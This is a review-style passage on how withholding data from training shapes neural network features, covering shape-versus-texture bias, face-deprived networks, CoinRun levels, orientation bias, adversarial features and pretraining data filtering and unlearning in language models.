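Stylizing images makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training images more varied. To separate these effects, Mummadi and colleagues trained small CNNs on edge maps, which show outlines without texture or color, and on several mixtures. They used 20 ImageNet categories and included ordinary photographs in a second stage of training. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

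| First-stage training images | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Edge maps served as a control for Geirhos and colleagues' explanation, because they encourage networks to use shape without adding variety of style. Training on edge maps produced a stronger shape bias than training on stylized photographs but did not improve robustness. Only the network trained solely on photographs gave fewer shape answers than the most robust network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They extended the findings to 200 categories and several other architectures.

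### Is the bias really towards texture?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test favored the original conclusion. The "texture" in these images also includes color and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, so the images contain more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

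They instead suppressed one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, then did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed color by converting images to gray. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy on these images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

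| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, the model that most closely resembled people, learns by matching images with their captions. The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

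This comparison is uneven because the two alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which may themselves confuse a network. Like ablation, suppression can also miss a property that a network uses if another property is enough to give the same answer.

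Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would therefore count as texture in the earlier study. Both results are consistent with a CNN that relies heavily on small details and less on the whole outline.

A control experiment in the original paper supports one of the objections. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the CNNs' texture bias became weaker.

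Kim and colleagues agree that the cue-conflict images are poor. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. But they also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They built a new test with 6,000 separate images of pure shape or pure texture. For each kind, a network's sensitivity is

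sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the right category among all the categories the network knows. A first place counts as 1 and a second place as 1/2. Dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The shape images come from ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. Easier texture categories would have raised the value, so a value near 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a network is neutral. The test is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether one is biased.

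These objections weaken the claim about ordinary CNNs more than the evidence that retraining has an effect. Geirhos and colleagues gave the ordinary and the retrained ResNet-50 the same test images, so flaws in those images can't easily explain a rise from 22% to 81%. In Kim and colleagues' test, three networks retrained to follow shape when the cues conflict also preferred shape significantly more than their baseline did (p = 0.018), but the same networks' increase on the cue-conflict images was not significant (p = 0.181).

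### Current vision and vision-language models

Training on ImageNet alone still tends to produce a preference for texture on cue-conflict images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds this preference in standard networks tested on images made from a smaller version of ImageNet, and a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift in networks trained to imitate a model of data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so mostly detect moving edges. These networks also lost more accuracy than the baseline when the researchers shuffled pieces of the image, but the paper describes the result as a change of preference, not as proof that the networks rely less on texture.

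Models trained on much larger collections lean towards shape. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in every OpenCLIP and DINOv2 model they tested. OpenCLIP learns from captioned images, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels. Tests with cue-conflict images had shown no clear shape preference across the OpenCLIP models.

Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model, so users can ask about a picture in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4V and the first Gemini, and measured a shape bias of 52.9% to 73.8% when they chose from a list of categories. Most scored higher than CLIP, the image network in many of them, which scored about 60%.

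Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. The weights stayed the same, so the model must already have had access to both shape and texture information. Instructions had a comparable effect on people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

A model that favors shape when shape and texture conflict may still need texture to recognize an object. *BareBones* (2026) tests vision-language models on shapes with all color and texture removed, and reports a "Texture Bias Cliff".

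## Withholding a category or a regularity from vision models

Style transfer changes the surface of every photograph but keeps every kind of object in the dataset. Xu and colleagues instead removed one kind, faces, from ImageNet and trained AlexNet on the remaining images. Because its weights started out random, the network could not have inherited a face system, as monkeys raised without seeing faces might have.

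### A network that saw no human faces

ImageNet has no face category, but people appear in many of its pictures. Xu and colleagues ran a face detector over the 1.28 million training images. Two people then separately looked for human and primate faces, including partial or tilted ones, and for cartoons, artworks and objects with humanlike faces. A single vote was enough to remove an image. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 images left, leaving a training set of 662,619 images in 736 categories.

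Their baseline was the standard AlexNet from PyTorch, a software library. Its training set included faces, but it also had nearly twice as many images and 264 more categories. There was no matched control, so the differences in the table may not all be due to faces.

| | Trained without faces | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing faces among 205 categories | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
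| Face-selective channels | 2 | 4 |
| Average selectivity of these channels | 1.29 | 3.63 |

For the two recognition tests, Xu and colleagues replaced the top layers with a new classifier and trained it on faces, including 250 photographs of each of the 133 people. The classifier's first layer has 177 million weights, so it could learn a lot on its own, and they did not test it on an untrained network. The scores show that the lower layers pass on enough information to tell faces apart, but not whether this results from training on objects.

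The channels provide more evidence of what formed inside the network. A channel in the last convolutional layer counted as face-selective if faces activated it significantly more than any of 204 kinds of object did. Its selectivity was its response to faces divided by its highest response to any of those kinds of object. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective channels.

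Finding one or two channels that respond most to faces is close to what chance would produce. The layer has 256 channels, and if the category each responded to most were random among the 205, about 1.2 channels would respond most to faces. Some of those would fail the significance test, though faces probably pass it more easily than most categories because they look so alike. Other results suggest that the channels' response to faces isn't just chance. They also preferred faces to tools in a second set of pictures, and their activity helped predict activity in the face areas of people watching the same videos. Still, the paper's term "face module" is too strong for one or two channels that respond about 30% more to faces than to something else.

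The evidence is better for what seeing faces adds. The standard network's face channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to upside-down ones, as people's face areas do. In the deprived network, the difference was not significant. Photographs mostly show faces upright, so this preference follows the content of the training images, and a smaller training set doesn't obviously explain the change. The deprived network's representations of faces were also more similar to those of bowling pins and less similar to one another. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why it was slightly better at telling people apart. They found the same pattern of recognition scores with ResNet-18, a newer CNN.

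Low selectivity doesn't necessarily make a feature less useful to a network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes networks trained to output two properties of an input, one simple and one complex. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the simple property accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. How common a property was in the training data also affected how strongly the networks represented it. Removing faces from the training data could therefore weaken a network's representation of faces more than its ability to recognize them.

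### How complete was the removal?

Xu and colleagues don't estimate how many faces they missed. If one in a thousand of the remaining images contained a face, the network would have trained on about 660 images with faces.

A bigger problem is that the researchers tried to remove only people, other primates and humanlike artifacts, while ImageNet also has more than a hundred breeds of dog. A dog's face has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, and the network had to tell the breeds apart. The experiment therefore shows what features can form without human faces, a weaker result than showing what can form without any faces.

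Ordinary objects can look like faces too. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) cites work by Gupta and Dobs in which a network relied on face-like features when it classified such objects as faces. But that network had been trained on real faces, so its errors don't show that a network could learn about eyes from a car's headlights.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a similar experiment with 500 ImageNet categories that the researchers had checked for recognizable faces. Some units already responded selectively to faces before training, and this selectivity fell after training on the face-free images. Xu and colleagues report no measurements from before training, so their channels may be left over from the random starting weights.

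### Training on fewer game levels

A researcher can also withhold variety. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over saws and enemies to reach a coin. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward when it got the coin. It used one small image at a time to choose an action and estimate its chance of success. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels the network would play.

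In the network trained on unlimited levels, the researchers found features for coins, saws and enemies in the third of five convolutional layers. To check that the network used these features, they edited its weights to remove the direction for saws. Deaths by saw rose from 0.4% to 12.8% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible raised deaths by saw to 32.2%, so the network must have had another way to detect them.

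With only 100 levels, most of this disappeared. The features picked out irrelevant background objects, and the estimated chance of success rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the same level of abstraction. For example, if the arrangement of objects varies, a network should develop features for objects.

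They then trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number, and two researchers rated eight features per network. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and affected the estimate in a way that made sense. The table shows averages of their published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features | Range of ratings |
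|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The ratings are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters didn't know how many levels each network had been trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the success estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Even so, the ranges for 1,000 and 10,000 levels are so far apart that the trend is probably real for this game.

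The cause of the trend is less clear. Hilton and colleagues think that varied levels force a network to develop features that also work on new levels, and that such general features are easier for people to understand. But from 100 to 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points while the share of interpretable features did not rise. Better generalization was therefore not enough to make more features interpretable, at least in this lower range.

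Some of the exceptions fit the hypothesis. CoinRun levels vary only in layout, and their objects always come from the same few pictures. The earlier layers seemed to have memorized arrangements of colors, and the later layers responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

Another result fits the hypothesis less well. When the researchers varied the objects' appearance and added noise, a standard feature visualization method still produced only clouds of color. They suggest that diversity may matter only to the extent that the task requires a network to deal with it. This is plausible, since a few pixels may be enough to recognize a saw however it is drawn. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could mean that the added diversity was the wrong kind. Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and no later study seems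 to have tested it directly.

Software could not simply replace the raters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that common automatic scores often do not distinguish trained language models from random ones. A better replication would hide the success estimate from the raters, fix the number of ratings in advance and include some untrained networks.

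### Rotating every photograph

Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones. People and many animals notice small changes of angle better near vertical and horizontal. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports the same bias in three networks trained on ImageNet. The bias might come from the photographs, but it could also come from the networks' design, because pixels form a square grid.

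Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, tested this by rotating the photographs. They trained VGG-16, another CNN, from random weights on images turned by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees, with four networks for each angle. A soft circular mask hid the straight borders of the pictures. The researchers then measured how well each layer distinguished neighboring angles. If a unit's average response to angle θ is f(θ) and the variance of its response is v(θ), its Fisher information is

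FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ)

where f′ is the slope of f. The value is high if a small turn changes the response by a lot compared with how much it varies between images at the same angle. Adding up the units gives the value for a layer.

When the training photographs were rotated, the networks' orientation bias rotated with them. In the middle and late layers, Fisher information peaked within a few degrees of the angles that were most common in training. More units preferred those angles, and these units were also the most narrowly tuned. Untrained networks had a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal in their last layers, less than a fifth as strong as that of a standard trained network, so the architecture contributes little to the bias.

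This is clearer evidence of instruction than the experiments on kittens raised among stripes, because the rotated photographs contained every angle and differed only in which angles were common. The bias was visible after 50,000 of the 400,000 training updates, while the networks were still improving at recognizing objects.

The effect on the earliest layers is uncertain. Henderson and Serences found little or no bias there, but their test images contained mostly coarse patterns, and units in these layers respond only to a tiny patch of the image. When they used fine gratings, many first-layer units of a standard network preferred vertical or horizontal ones. *But Still It Moves* found that first-layer units in a network that estimates the direction of motion preferred some directions, even though all directions were equally common in training. After comparing networks trained on upright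 photographs, rotated photographs and random dots, the paper attributes these preferences to the statistics of still images.

Units can apparently learn to respond to angles without photographs. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites a 1986 study by Linsker in which networks trained on random noise still learned filters for edges at particular angles. A network's design and learning rule can produce such filters, and the training images determine which angles the network distinguishes best.

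*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared different ways of including blurred images in training. It found that networks needed a mixture of blurred and sharp images to recognize objects from coarse patterns, but that the extent and timing of blurring had no meaningful effect on how much the networks' representations reflected shape in a separate set of pictures.

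### Learning from patterns that people cannot see

A change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it usually exploits real patterns in photographs rather than a flaw in one particular network. These patterns help predict the category, but people can't see them and a faint change can reverse them.

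For two categories, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f(x) of an image x is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is *robust* if it stays useful after the most harmful permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

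To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They changed each photograph slightly until an ordinary trained network put it in a chosen wrong category, then labeled it with that category. To a person, the photographs look mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these photographs and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. They did the same with a subset of ImageNet.

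| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed new label per category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed labels, every dog might be labeled "cat", so what people can see in the pictures is consistently paired with the wrong answer. A network that relied on it would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The score of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, is therefore strong evidence that the network learned from the invisible patterns.

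The result with random labels is weaker because the faint changes can also nudge visible features slightly towards the new label, and random labels provide nothing to outweigh this leakage. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labeled pictures and 6.8% after training on those with fixed labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so leakage could explain a larger share than that comparison suggests. The 6.8% is below chance, so there is no sign of leakage with fixed labels.

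Ilyas and colleagues also tried to withhold the non-robust features. They took a network trained to resist adversarial changes and, for each photograph x, adjusted an unrelated picture x_r to minimize

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

where g gives the activations just before the network's output. The new picture then contains the features that this network uses, while its other features have no connection with the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced networks that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source. Networks trained on those pictures were accurate but had almost no resistance, so the procedure itself doesn't create it.

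All of these datasets depend on a network already trained on the original photographs, so they show which patterns are sufficient but not which ones a network would learn on its own. The patterns must still occur in natural images, because otherwise the new networks would have failed on unaltered photographs.

Some adversarial examples do not rely on such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and networks could not learn the categories from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this work by separating examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that the patterns help ordinary classifiers but questions whether they count as real features under other training methods.

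### Substitutes in natural images

The four main experiments differ in how easily a network could make up for what was missing.

| Experiment | Missing from training | What formed anyway | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Human and primate faces | One or two weakly selective channels | Faces of other animals |
| Hilton and colleagues | Variety of levels | Near-perfect play on familiar levels | Background objects that reveal the position in a level |
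| Henderson and Serences | The usual excess of vertical and horizontal edges | A bias towards other angles | None obvious |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Visible patterns that match the label | 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Invisible patterns, left in on purpose |

Rotation gives the cleanest result because it changes the whole image and can be measured exactly. Removing a category is harder because its parts and arrangements also occur in other images. *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025) reports a simple case with toy bricks. Networks trained on a biased selection of colors or poses did much worse on new images, but a biased selection of orientations did no harm. One explanation in the paper is that the bricks contain many angles and curves, so any one angle is hard to remove from the training set.

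The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues also show the limits of checking images by eye. People can confirm that a set of pictures contains no recognizable faces, but a network may learn from regularities that they would never notice. Lee and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty with their simulated chick chamber because they had chosen everything the camera could see. Researchers could remove faces from computer-generated scenes just as reliably, but they would have to make the scenes varied enough that a network couldn't succeed by relying on background cues, as one did with 100 levels of CoinRun.

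## Withholding a whole subject from language-model pretraining

AI laboratories sometimes remove a whole subject from a language model's pretraining data, the large general corpus it learns from first, usually to prevent misuse. This filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the subject at all. Developers can instead train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, or apply unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. But if the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

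To test a filter, researchers train one model on the filtered text and a baseline on the unfiltered text. Each pair of models is a controlled-rearing experiment on a much larger scale than the studies of grammar. A developer may be glad if the filter also removes some indirect evidence about the subject, but a researcher studying the origins of features wants to know which text taught the model what.

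### Medical text, by document and by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

The simplest filter deletes whole documents. One such filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed many medical tokens, because they are scattered through documents on other subjects. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

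Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Loss masking left medical tokens in the text as context. The other method, which they call removal, masked the loss and also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it.

To label the tokens, the researchers started with a public sparse autoencoder for a larger language model. One AI model described each of its features in words, and another picked out the medical ones. About 600 remained after the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained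 a small classifier to predict the labels. Its predictions differed from them on about 11% of tokens.

The filters were set to remove between 3% and 50% of tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened predictions of biology papers less. The largest models trained with either filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other subjects.

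The models answered some medical questions with non-medical content. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models wrote that a cold involves low temperatures. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Loss masking had kept medical words in that model's context without training it to predict them, and it apparently learned little about what "botulism" means.

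In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a loss-matched slowdown. Suppose a model trained on filtered text with compute C_f reaches a loss L_f on medical text. They estimate the compute C_b at which a baseline would reach the same loss, using the fact that loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

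L_b ∝ C_b^(−α)

slowdown = C_f / C_b, where L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as a baseline trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

A small exponent α turns modest differences in loss into large slowdowns. If α were 0.1, for example, a loss 10% higher would mean a 2.6-fold slowdown, and a loss twice as high would mean a slowdown of about 1,000-fold. The figure of 7,000 is also an extrapolation, because a baseline trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest model would be smaller than any model in the series. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this study, so the smallest model took about 900 times less compute than the largest.

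The measure also favors token filtering. The medical test text had been stripped of unrelated tokens, so it consisted mostly of tokens of a kind these models never learned to predict. A high loss on this text partly reflects missing vocabulary, as with the models that had never read "himself". Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking acts directly on this measure, which is why they added the exam questions and written answers. On those tests, token filtering still did more damage than document filtering, but far less than 200 times as much.

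Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend after withholding viral proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew because the unfiltered ones improved faster with size, so it doesn't mean that larger filtered models do worse on the withheld subject than smaller ones.

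### Filtering hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biology that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They erred on the side of removing too much, and repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. General abilities did not noticeably decline. On questions about the withheld subject, the filtered models scored at chance when completing a sentence, but somewhat better when given the answer choices, perhaps because the choices gave clues.

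However, the filtered models could use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. They lacked the facts but could still read text about the subject, an ability that must have come from the rest of the corpus.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so each filtered model had as many training examples as its unfiltered counterpart. Accuracy on questions about the withheld subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Standard tests of other abilities showed no significant drop.

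Two thirds of the margin therefore remained after filtering. The remainder may come partly from documents that the filter missed, and partly from ordinary chemistry and biology or from clues in the answer choices. The baseline also had little knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues chose this filter setting after comparing several, which tends to make the result look better.

### Removing single facts

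Experiments on single facts make it easier to trace what a filter leaves behind. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that contained both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and their models still recalled many of the facts. They also tried the reverse, moving such documents from the next stretch of training into the current one. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them, even though the original models had learned every one by the end of the next stretch.

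For the many science questions that don't have two names to search for, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that a search engine ranked as most relevant. On one set of questions that the smaller model had learned, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% when the search matched words, and to 59.4% when it used a neural network to match meaning. Always giving the most common answer would score 25%. Word matching lowered accuracy more in all six comparisons, but it never removed all of the knowledge.

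In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can learn a fact from another language, a route that a filter can easily overlook. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text with 500 facts removed in different ways, then tested it in Persian on multiple-choice questions, each with five similar answers.

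| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Full | – | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Subject's name kept, in neutral sentences only | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The last row rules out the amount of text as the cause. Removing sentences with both names left much of the knowledge in place, probably because a document can name a person in one sentence and the birthplace in the next. Some knowledge also crossed over from English, though not much. With no Persian sentences about the subject, the model got 39.9% of the facts right that it had answered correctly in English, compared with 24.4% of those it hadn't.

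Unfamiliar names don't seem to explain the low score in the fourth row, since putting the names back in neutral sentences lowered it further. But those sentences were repetitive, and Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetition itself may have done harm.

### Relearning as a test of absence

A model that fails every question about a subject may lack the knowledge or may have it but not express it. One way to investigate is to train the model on that subject and measure how quickly it catches up with the baseline. It should catch up faster if it already has the knowledge than if it has to learn it from scratch.

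Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, but its loss dropped steeply within a few steps of further training. At 1.8 billion parameters, it caught up with the unfiltered baseline after 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal, and 1.5 times fewer than the one trained with document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that their filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

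However, slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) describes models that researchers discouraged from learning medicine during pretraining. At every size, these models resisted relearning it more than twice as well as models trained on filtered text alone, and missing text can't explain the difference. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that relearning speed can also depend on how a network's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change its outputs.

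Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge was there, because a model that knows a lot of biology may just learn medicine quickly. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used a stricter test. He taught small language models the birthplaces of invented people, made the models unlearn 48 of these, then retrained them on 24 of the 48 and tested them on the other 24. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so if these models improve more than a model that never learned about those people, this suggests that they kept some of their earlier knowledge.

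To check such tests, Kaleem built models in which he knew whether the 48 facts were encoded. One had never learned them. In others, he froze the lower layers during unlearning, so those layers still encoded the facts. The two kinds of model were hard to tell apart by their answers, but probes and the relearning test distinguished them. When he applied both tests to two common unlearning methods, the results conflicted. Probes found about as little as in the model that had never learned the facts, but the unlearned models relearned the facts faster than that model learned them.

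Every unlearned model gave the true birthplace a far lower probability than the model trained without the facts did. A lack of training data about a person should not make the true birthplace especially unlikely, so this also suggests that unlearning suppressed the facts. The same comparison could help identify suppression in larger models, as long as a model trained without the facts is available.

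### What the filtered models represent

*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared image classifiers that had undergone unlearning with networks retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearning method whose accuracy was closest to that of the retrained networks produced the least similar features for those images.

For language models trained on filtered text, the evidence about features comes mainly from probes. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others, and these worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the baseline, especially at larger sizes. But in the smallest models, token filtering made probes much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, the medical probes found a direction for unfamiliar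 tokens, which coincides with medicine because the filter removed medical text, and their accuracy doesn't show that a feature for medicine forms without such text.

A probe for a second withheld subject would test this explanation. For example, if a model trained without medicine or law can't distinguish between the two subjects, it has a feature for unfamiliar text rather than a separate feature for each subject.

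In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, probes used attention patterns to predict which parts of a protein touch. Filtering proteins out of the pretraining data lowered the probes' accuracy on those proteins by less than three percentage points. The feature is probably real here, since all proteins fold under the same physical laws and a model can learn about contact from the remaining ones.

Neither result identifies the circuits involved. O'Brien and colleagues note that there is little research on the mechanisms behind a model's ignorance, and they released their models partly to support such work. Comparing a filtered model with its baseline through a crosscoder would also require training a second baseline, which at this size takes about 190 times as much computation as training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

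## Reading a feature that forms although its evidence was withheld

Rathi and Radford's probes could still pick out medical tokens in models trained without medical text. A feature that seems to form without its evidence has at least five possible explanations, and a different test helps check each one.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Audit the filter, then put some removed examples back | The filter missed many examples, or a few restored ones make a large difference |
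| Artefact of measurement | Give the method a control task | It also finds something that the network can't have learned |
| Structure present before training | Measure an untrained network | The feature is already there |
| Inductive bias acting during training | Train a different architecture on the same altered corpus | The feature forms in one architecture but not in the other |
| Generalization from indirect evidence | Remove the suspected source too, with a matched control | The feature weakens more than in the control |

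It makes sense to run the tests in this order because leakage or a faulty measurement would make the later results hard to interpret, and because the first three tests need few new models. The last two explanations can both be true. Many rules fit any given corpus, so a network that generalizes from indirect evidence must also have a bias towards some of them.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher removes every sentence with a noun between subject and verb, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", from a corpus of 5 million sentences. Transformers trained on the rest still choose the right verb in such sentences 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the baseline. The two nouns in each test item differ in number, so a model that always matched the verb to the nearer noun would score 0%. A linear probe at the second noun ("cabinet" in the example) predicts the subject's number with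 88% accuracy.

The researcher reads 2,000 of the remaining sentences and finds one that the filter missed, which suggests that it missed about 2,500 in the whole corpus (95% interval: about 60 to 14,000). Putting 14,000 removed sentences back raises accuracy to only 82%. The network may learn more from the first few such sentences than from later ones, but the missed sentences probably explain only a small part of the 30 points by which accuracy exceeds guessing.

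As a control task, the researcher gives every noun a random label and fits the same kind of probe to predict the subject's label. This probe scores 60%, so a probe's capacity to memorize doesn't explain the 88%.

The probe scores 72% on an untrained Transformer, so training adds only 16 points to its accuracy. But the untrained network chooses the right verb just 50% of the time, so the ability to choose it comes from training.

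An LSTM used in place of the Transformer scores 94% when trained on the original corpus and 62% when trained on the altered one. Both architectures can learn the rule from direct examples, but the Transformer does much better without them.

The researcher then also removes sentences with anything else between subject and verb, such as "the keys probably are here". The Transformer's accuracy falls to 58%, compared with 79% after removing the same number of matched sentences instead. The Transformer apparently learned most of the withheld pattern from these simpler cases. The remaining 8 points above guessing could come from leakage or from indirect evidence that the researcher hasn't thought of.

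### Face-selective units without training

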